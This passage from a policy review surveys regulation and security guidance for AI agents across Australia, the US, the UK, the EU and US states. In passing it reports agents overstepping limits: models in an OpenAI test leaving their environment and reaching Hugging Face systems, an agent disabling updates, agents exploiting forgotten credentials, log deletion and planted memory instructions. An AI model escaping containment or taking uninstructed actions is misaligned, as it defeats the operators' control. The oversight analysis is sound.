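- Designing: give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of agents and their roles, and refuse access to any agent that isn't in it. Build in points where a person can interrupt, approve or reverse the agent's work. An agent approved for low-risk tasks should be unable to progress to riskier ones by itself.
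- Developing: test for specification gaming, and evaluate the agent at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. Restrict it to an approved list of tools and versions. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, or to delegate without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
- Deploying: name in the organisation's policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Increase access and autonomy in phases, write explicit "do-not-do" rules, make the agent stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain, and deny it write access to the logs.
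- Operating: monitor the agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and compare its current objectives with the approved ones. Check identity and authorisation at every request, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse before the agent takes them. The designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary and never leave that decision to the agent. Dayos, the Singapore company that sorted its IT tickets into three tiers, only partly meets this standard because its agent does the sorting.

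The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, but the agencies don't rank them, so a company that can adopt only ten has to work out which ten matter most. The agencies say the organisation should decide who is legally accountable, but they don't say who that should be. The guidance mentions bias briefly, as one of the patterns to monitor and as something that interactions between agents can amplify.

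### Low-risk tasks and the case for wider use

In their introduction, the agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process. In the conclusion, though, they describe low-risk tasks as the starting point for deployment. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

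Much of the case for wider use of agents comes from cyber defence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, presenting comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, argues that agents are especially useful there because threats are growing and agents work at speed and scale. The comments reflect the views of companies already implementing agents, so they are not neutral. But on 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also said that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It was responding to an OpenAI test in which models left their testing environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

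Defending a network is rarely low-risk or non-sensitive. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues list security agents as a possible use but note an elevated risk because security data is so sensitive. Organisations that took the word "only" literally would have to give up one of the uses the agencies themselves consider most promising.

The agencies recommend adopting agents in stages. In its July statement, the directorate advises starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. In a blog post reproduced by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that agents can be beneficial, including in cyber defence, but also tells organisations to start small.

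Neither body says what evidence would justify moving to the next stage. The joint guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. Yet the agencies say that many existing evaluations are sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organisation that follows the advice strictly could therefore remain at the first stage for a long time. The advice works better for reversible tasks, where expanding an agent's scope by mistake does less harm.

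### Australia's rules for its own agencies

Australia added statements on agents to its government AI technical standard in June 2026. They are for government agencies, which must continue to follow the rest of the standard, and they separate what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. The Australian Government makes three criteria mandatory:

- Accountability (AGT.1.1): agencies must define responsibilities for agents and assign human accountability for the resulting decisions.
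- Oversight (AGT.1.2): agencies must keep a human in the loop or on the loop, and intervene when necessary.
- Explanation (AGT.1.3): agencies must explain how the system makes decisions.

In general usage, a human in the loop approves actions before they happen, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. The standard accepts either, so it makes oversight mandatory but not prior approval. Under the same criterion, the government lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions and documented escalation pathways. It doesn't specify which decisions an agent must escalate, to whom, or how quickly, so two government agencies could comply with very different arrangements.

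Australia's standard is stricter on accountability than IMDA's framework, which lets an organisation trace an agent to a supervising agent. It calls for a human to be accountable even where agents make decisions autonomously over several steps, or where many agents contribute to the outcome. Agencies may also need to define accountability for data from outside sources, such as a website or another organisation's agent.

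To provide explanations, the government suggests recording the reasoning a model writes before it answers. IMDA warns that such reasoning can mislead, so a reviewer would do better to compare it with the record of the agent's actions, which the standard also calls for.

The government lists memory under "should", recommending that agencies decide what an agent may store and for how long, protect memory against leaks and poisoning, and set rules for contradictory entries. Such rules might help with the planted instructions in IMDA's OpenClaw example, though those instructions didn't contradict each other.

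### NIST's unfinished work on identity and controls

In the US, NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative and several related projects. Much of what it has published specifically on agents consists of questions and proposals:

| Work | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | February 2026 | Draft; no practice guide yet |
| Security control overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems | Proposed August 2025 | No draft yet |
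| Guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens | September 2026 | Final, but not specific to agents |
| Key practices for incidents in training and evaluation | October 2026 | Version 1.0; voluntary |
| Report on a workshop about AI incidents | November 2026 | Final, but a record of discussion, with no requirements |

In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey what it intends to do, and how to tie its actions to the person who approved them. They also ask about combined data. An employee may be entitled to see several documents separately but not the conclusion an agent reaches by combining them, and ordinary access controls check only the documents.

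The project covers agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. A company that follows the eventual guide may therefore know what its own purchasing agent is allowed to do but have no way to check the agent that a supplier sends to negotiate.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NCCoE has released a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis. NIST drew on the responses for a blog post in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. NIST (2026) finalised its token guidelines on 15 September, and the identity project plans to apply them to agents.

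NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, describes mistakes organisations are already making. People share their passwords with agents, which leaves no reliable way to tell whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. They also run agents under a user's local account, with access to everything that user can reach. Even strict limits may not be enough, because an agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. This last risk comes from the agent's own behaviour, although organisations can reduce it by removing old credentials.

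The post also qualifies the usual advice on human approval. A user whose agent keeps asking for access can learn to click "allow" automatically, much as people flooded with login notifications by an attacker sometimes approve one to make them stop. NIST calls this consent fatigue and argues that it undermines the accountability that approval should provide. One remedy in development is for a person to approve a plan for the whole task in advance. This reduces the number of requests, but the person has to foresee more of what could go wrong.

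The control overlays would be closer to a checklist. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and adapts them for a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* sets out plans for overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. NIST aimed to address one use at a time and to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

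NIST's project to develop SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems began with predictive AI, and an annotated outline for that use came out in January 2026. The project's page still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. They would protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they are better suited to an agent that leaks a file or corrupts a database than to one that treats people unfairly while the data stays secure.

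### A definition of incidents that agents cause themselves

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with NSA and CISA, the two US security agencies that also worked on the five-country guidance. It gives the clearest US answer on what separates an attack from an agent's own behaviour. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to deployers.

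The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies and controls can be "explicit or implicit", so unwritten rules count. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the action. If an agent follows a hidden instruction in an email, the agencies count its action as instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

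The definition applies differently to the two agents in the behaviour category of the five-country examples. The patch agent followed a malicious insider's instructions, so its deletion of the logs falls outside the definition. The uptime agent falls within it if disabling updates breached a policy and was significant enough. An incident can still belong to the category if an organisation's mistake contributed to it, because the agencies include agents that exploit a misconfiguration introduced by human error. Their other examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised communication with outsiders.

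The definition is less clear about honest mistakes by users. Suppose an employee tells an agent to buy a $20,000 machine, mistakenly believing that company policy allows it. The employee is not an adversary and may not be the "operator", a term the agencies leave undefined. Whether the purchase was "uninstructed" depends on whose instructions count.

The practices also cover near-misses, in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen. Organisations should prepare for incidents and near-misses by stating the task's scope and limits in the agent's instructions, restricting its network access, and building a way to stop it quickly. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Most workplace software does not need such a pessimistic assumption, but the practices are primarily for the most capable agents.

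None of this guidance establishes who is responsible for an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Other standards bodies

International work on agents is spread over many organisations. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists ISO, IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and the ITU-T among those working on AI standards, along with the W3C, which sets standards for the web, and the IETF, which sets them for the internet. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Definitions of agentic AI also differ. The five-country guidance and IMDA's framework cover single agents, but the OECD's usual definition does not, so an organisation can't assume that two documents on "agentic AI" apply to the same systems.

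OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes lists of the main risks to applications. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, but warn that the 2025 list for language models focuses on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They also refer readers to OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications.

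## Guidance from data protection and financial regulators

Security agencies tell each organisation to decide who is accountable for its agents, but the laws that data protection and financial regulators enforce already settle much of this question. So far, these regulators have mostly explained how those laws apply to agents instead of writing new ones. Their papers on agents create no new duties, but the regulators can fine a company that breaches existing laws.

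The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, plans no extra regulations for AI because it thinks existing frameworks deal with many of the risks and leave firms room to adapt. On 30 October 2026, the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement through the DRCF, the forum in which the four co-operate. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers.

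### Who decides how an agent uses personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it give most duties to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. An AI agent is neither, because only people and organisations can hold these roles.

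Spain's data protection authority, in the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), treats an agent as a means that controllers and processors choose for handling data. An organisation that puts an agent to work therefore keeps whatever role it had before. The regulation's definitions usually lead to the following division:

| Party | Usual role | What can change it |
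|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as a shop whose agent answers customers | Controller | It is a processor if it runs the agent for another company and on that company's instructions |
| Supplier that hosts the agent or its model | Processor | It is a controller for data it uses for its own ends, such as training a new model |
| Outside service the agent calls, such as an airline | Controller for the data it needs for its own business | It is a processor if it only carries out the deployer's instructions |
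| Employee who gives the agent tasks | Neither; acts for the employer | The employee may become a controller by using the data for private ends |
| Consumer with a personal assistant | Neither, if the use is purely personal | The exemption doesn't cover business use, or the company that supplies the assistant |

A contract can record these roles but can't change them, because they legally depend on who makes the decisions in practice. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) reports that the Spanish authority finds responsibilities harder to determine when an agent acts autonomously, and wants a specific analysis of the roles. For example, if an agent picks an outside translation service mid-task, the deployer may have sent personal data to a company it has never heard of and has no contract with.

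The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. The ICO treats the division of roles along an agent's supply chain as a problem and explores four scenarios for how agents might develop over the next two to five years. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance. A company can use the report to anticipate the ICO's concerns, but not to prove that a particular division of roles is correct.

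France's data protection authority, the CNIL, pays more attention to the user in a note on agents that it published with the country's AI and Digital Council on 20 July 2026. In these systems a central agent directs several specialised ones, and the CNIL (2026) warns that people lose control over where their data goes. It considers the GDPR's principles under strain but still essential, and notes that the EU AI Act has no specific rules for agents. According to the compliance company TrustArc (2026), the CNIL published a non-binding article on 5 August about measures organisations can take.

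### Data used for a purpose nobody chose

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a controller may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. An agent that plans its own steps can break this rule without anyone intending it to.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's agent handles complaints about late deliveries and starts sorting customers by the medicines they buy to decide whom to answer first. The pharmacy holds this data lawfully and the agent has permission to read it, but customers gave their details to obtain medicine, and health data has extra protection.

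The pharmacy can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent chose the purpose. The pharmacy chose the agent's goal and access, and as a controller it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. According to the ICO, part of the problem is that organisations may define purposes very broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. "Improving customer service", for instance, is hardly a specified purpose, because it could cover almost anything the pharmacy's agent might do.

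Some steps an agent invents still serve the original purpose. If the same agent looked up a customer's address to trace a parcel, this would help resolve the complaint. For less obvious cases, the GDPR lists factors to consider, including the link between the old and new purposes, the nature of the data and the consequences for the person. An agent may take the step in seconds, before a human can weigh these factors, so the deployer has to limit in advance which data the agent can combine.

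Responsibility is less clear when the supplier runs the agent. If a processor breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes of processing itself, the regulation treats it as the controller for that processing. It is uncertain whether an unprompted choice by a hosted agent counts as its supplier's decision. If it does, the supplier has a controller's duties towards people it may know nothing about; otherwise, the deployer is responsible for conduct it neither chose nor could easily see.

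This gives "unauthorised" a different meaning from the one in Singapore's framework, where an agent's authority comes from the organisation's own policies, procedures and instructions. Data protection law limits what the organisation can authorise, so a manager's approval would not have made the pharmacy's ranking lawful.

An agent that sends a customer's file to the wrong person causes a personal data breach, even if the software allowed it. The controller normally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Many companies will need good logs to meet that deadline.

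An agent's memory adds a further difficulty because details stored for one task can resurface in another. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* lists memory, planning, proactivity and the ability to act among the features to which the AEPD applies the GDPR's duties. The AEPD also suggests ways to reduce the risks, but it doesn't assess any specific use of an agent, so each controller must still assess its own.

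### When an agent makes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

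Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* explains that agents make the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 more relevant because the Act relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions. Organisations can now make many such decisions without fitting them into one of the EU's three exceptions. They must still tell people about the decision and let them challenge it, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A lender may therefore have more freedom to use the same agent in the UK than in Spain.

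Both versions depend on whether a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. A clerk who approves two hundred of an agent's refusals in an hour probably doesn't. The override rates and response times that IMDA suggests for checking approvers could therefore also serve as legal evidence. A company that found from these measures that its staff never disagreed with the agent would have trouble arguing that they made the decisions.

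It can also be hard to say which of an agent's steps is the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for a manager who interviews only the top five, so the rule on automated decisions may still cover the agent even when a person takes the last step.

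These rules protect individuals, so a limited company that an agent rejects can't rely on them. They also let a person contest a single decision, which helps little if that person doesn't know the agent treated a whole group worse. That person may have a discrimination claim instead.

### A named manager for each area

UK financial regulation also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most financial firms, a firm gives the regulator a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager for not taking the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

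The regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate, but in practice managers need records of what they knew, asked and decided, because these are their main defence. The regime also doesn't decide who compensates a customer. A customer who loses money because of an AI agent complains to the firm, whether or not the manager did anything wrong.

Firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, FCA rules that require them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers and to support customers' financial objectives. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator would use both sets of rules to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents. She said the new risks came mainly from how fast agents act, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

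UK Finance (2025), the banking trade body, told the DRCF regulators that it was unclear how existing principles applied to agents, particularly on liability and definitions. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee accepted that existing rules might be adequate, but wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection applied to AI and how much assurance it expected from senior managers.

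The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance. His review, published in July 2026, made seven recommendations. According to Freshfields (2026), its central idea is that customers and firms are moving from getting help from AI to delegating decisions to it. Mills expected this to put growing pressure on the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty, and recommended adapting the framework in a "disciplined and progressive" way. Both regimes stay as they are, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, though the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

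The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and firms' tests in its AI Lab. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. Examples show managers what other firms have done well or badly, but not how much is enough to satisfy the regulator.

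### What a firm must be able to show

The FCA followed with more specific expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They are for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm must show it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and which controls those risks need. This applies whether the firm built the agent or bought it.

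The FCA warns that agents pursuing legitimate aims have gained access to sensitive systems and data where safeguards such as strict access controls were missing. *AI Agent Governance*, a blog post by the compliance software vendor Policy Authority, quotes this warning and adds its own recommendation that firms keep a register of what each agent may access, decide and do. Without a similar record, a firm would struggle to show that it understands its agents' access.

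According to Policy Authority, the FCA expects the senior managers who answer for a business area's AI models to take "reasonable steps" to learn what could go wrong and to supervise the models properly. Otherwise, each manager could say another was responsible. If a bank's lending division uses an agent, for example, the head of lending can't leave the matter entirely to the head of technology. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms must also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have delegated.

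The FCA expects controls that manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations", and appropriate arrangements for escalating problems. A firm that reviewed its agent's trades only the next morning would not be managing the risks in real time. Managing them in stress situations is more demanding, since a control that works on a normal day may fail when markets fall and thousands of customers' agents try to sell at once. Being able to stop an agent quickly is an obvious way to meet both requirements. Policy Authority advises firms to rehearse stopping an agent, and to check that they can suspend a supplier's agent without waiting for the supplier's help desk.

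Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If it is halfway through moving a customer's savings, the firm needs to know which payments have gone out and who will complete or reverse the transfer. A shutdown plan therefore needs staff who can take over the work as well as a kill switch.

### Agents that customers bring

A bank has much less control over an agent that a customer sends than over its own agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities doing so could create.

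One such liability is for refunds. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment. If a customer tells an agent to spend up to £200 on a flight and it spends £900, the customer consented to a purchase but arguably not to that one. The bank, however, may have received a valid instruction with the right credentials and had no way of knowing about the limit.

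Banks would need to see the limit on an agent's authority as well as the agent's identity. To achieve this, the Mills Review proposes that customers should be able to give agents bounded, revocable and verifiable authority, and that each agent should have an identity separate from its owner's, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The UK doesn't yet define agent identity, and Mills was concerned that companies' competing standards would not work together. NIST's project on agent identity won't solve this soon because it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The FCA is therefore asking firms to establish facts without a common technical method for doing so.

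Business Quarter reports that the FCA's advice to consumers includes approving each transaction or letting the agent work within set limits, and finding out what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong. Approving each payment gives the clearest evidence of consent but risks consent fatigue.

### When a technology company needs authorisation

The Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty apply to regulated firms, and a company that makes a general assistant may not be one. Its maker probably needs no authorisation if the assistant only explains what a mortgage is, but arranging mortgages may count as credit broking. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", so that customers don't know which protections they have.

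The FCA judges the need for authorisation by what an agent does. According to Albu, calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove that need, and payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice may all require authorisation. A feature added after launch can also take a product across the regulatory boundary. The FCA says it will keep assessing these services as they change and will intervene against unauthorised ones if necessary. It also notes that Parliament sets the boundary, which limits how far the FCA can extend its rules to agents on its own.

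### Agents that change without notice

An agent can change in ways its deployer did not choose. A supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, so customers deal with a different system from the one the bank tested. Managers can object that they cannot take reasonable steps if they don't know about the change. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, acknowledged in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is probably unrealistic to rely on a human to check every action. She thought more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability might be needed.

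The FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible even if a third party supplies the agent. The law requires only reasonable steps, so a manager who could not have foreseen a particular fault in an update has a defence. But managers can foresee that suppliers will update their models, and they can prepare by negotiating for advance notice, keeping to a fixed version where the supplier offers one, repeating a standard set of tests every day, and enforcing spending limits in software that the model cannot alter. If a supplier makes all of this impossible, it may have been unreasonable to let its agent handle money at all.

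This reply is convincing for payments and trades, where a fixed limit holds however the model behaves, but less so for advice. After an update, an agent might recommend slightly riskier funds to older customers without crossing any limit or failing a standard test. Firms already have to monitor how their customers fare and put problems right, so they should eventually notice. But a manager who had taken every step listed above could still not find out for months, and by then many people may have followed the advice.

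## Legal duties of developers and deployers

Legislatures wrote most AI statutes before agents were common, and few statutes mention agents. Many still cover agents because they define AI broadly. These statutes impose duties that apply before any harm occurs, whereas victims usually have to seek compensation under other law, such as product liability. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most detailed duties.

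### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The "deployer" uses the system for professional purposes.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent sold to filter job applications is therefore high-risk, but one sold to order office supplies is not, even if its mistakes could lose a lot of money. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory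 tasks, but never those that profile people.

### Duties for high-risk agents

Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the result. For a hiring agent, one such risk is that it rejects candidates without the recruiter's approval. The Act has no separate term for unauthorised actions, so the duty to prevent them is only implied.

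The duty on bias is more explicit. Providers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. But a hiring agent can acquire a bias after launch, for example from websites it reads about candidates or from its memory of whom a manager preferred. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and representative, but this does little to prevent bias from websites the agent finds by itself.

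Checking whether an agent treats ethnic groups differently usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments adopted in 2026 widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

A high-risk system must also log events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the Act doesn't list what they must contain. A log could arguably comply without showing who the agent was acting for or who approved the action, which an investigator would need to know to decide whether it was authorised.

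The Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse its output and stop it, and they should be aware of automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance, and a stop button is little use if an agent rejects 300 applicants in a minute. However, oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, and a regulator could use that requirement to demand approval checkpoints for a fast agent.

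Deployers must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also follow the provider's instructions, which limit what they may do with an agent. The Act has no equivalent rule for an agent that acts against its deployer's instructions.

### Why general-purpose agents fit poorly

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. This rule works well for a product with one use, such as software for scoring exams, but a general-purpose agent can do many kinds of work, and its provider may not know which a customer will choose.

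Suppose a company buys an office assistant whose terms of use exclude hiring, and a manager tells it to pick the ten best candidates from 300 applications. The company has arguably changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation and evidence about data for a model it didn't train. The original provider, which knows the most about the system, would normally have to help, but if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to and could end up with the fewest duties.

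The question is harder still if nobody asks for the ranking. The manager might tell the assistant to deal with a full inbox, and the assistant might rank the job applications there and reject the weakest. Neither the provider nor the company chose this use. The Act has no test for when an agent's own choice counts as a change of purpose by its deployer, though the company arguably accepted this use by giving the agent access to the inbox. Data protection law has a similar difficulty when an agent uses personal data for a purpose nobody chose.

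The concept of intended purpose spares the maker of a general assistant from meeting the requirements for every conceivable use. It also prevents a provider from relying entirely on exclusions in small print, because sales material counts too. An advertisement aimed at recruiters would undermine a term that forbids use in hiring. AAIF, an industry foundation for agentic AI, advises companies to document an agent's job and where its output will be used. Blocking the assistant's access to applicants' files would be a stronger protection than documentation, because it would keep the agent from taking on hiring tasks.

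### What the Commission says, and when the duties apply

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, although agents are not a separate category. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has an interface. The Commission highlights the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design.

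The developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, including risks from the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in this category. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

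Agents that deal with people must also be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF notes that the Commission's guidelines on this duty give agents as an example. The guidelines are not binding but are meant to influence how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The duty covers contact with people, so it doesn't help a supplier's software recognise that another company's agent has placed an order.

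The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley reports. They moved the main dates for high-risk systems, originally August 2026 for most:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on manipulation and other prohibited practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
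| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August must mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The rules on risk management, bias, logs and oversight therefore do not bind anyone yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Act also has a grace period for older systems. In general, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only once its design changes significantly. Agents change often, and a regulator would have to decide whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. If it is not, an agent launched in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

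### State laws on frontier developers

The US has no federal statute with comparable duties, so the states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

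California's law defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. This comes close to naming unauthorised action, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that emptied one company's bank account would fall far short of that threshold. The law also places no duties on companies that deploy agents.

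### Discrimination law and Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, was much closer to the EU's approach. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the act from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law covers automated technology used to make "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. It also drops the requirement for deployers to run risk management programmes, according to the privacy organisation EPIC.

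After the repeal and replacement of its AI Act, Colorado still requires mainly notice, disclosure, record-keeping, and human review and reconsideration, according to Proskauer. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by January clarifying the disclosures. The new law applies when the technology materially influences a decision in one of the covered domains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. An agent that ranks loan applicants for a bank employee could meet this test even though the employee makes the final decision. The applicant could then ask a person to reconsider, but the law would not have required anyone to test the agent for bias beforehand.

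The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that under Colorado's new law, developers and deployers can be liable for discrimination according to their relative fault under existing anti-discrimination law, and that contract terms shielding either from liability for its own violations are void. A large vendor therefore can't use its standard terms to make a small customer pay for the vendor's discrimination. Singapore's framework, by contrast, relies on contracts to divide responsibility. Potential liability may also restore some of the incentive to test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will use governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care.

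Other states differ on whether discrimination must be deliberate to be unlawful. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on protected grounds, while Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate. If a hiring agent unintentionally ranked older applicants lower, its deployer could be in breach of the Illinois law but probably not of the Texas AI statute.

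### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would supersede state laws the administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. However, an executive order can't override a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

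In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, mainly on free speech grounds. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated equal protection, and that Colorado's attorney general then agreed to delay enforcement. The legislature replaced the act the following month. Federal pressure was only one reason. Polis had signed the original with reservations, and attempts to amend it had already failed in 2025.

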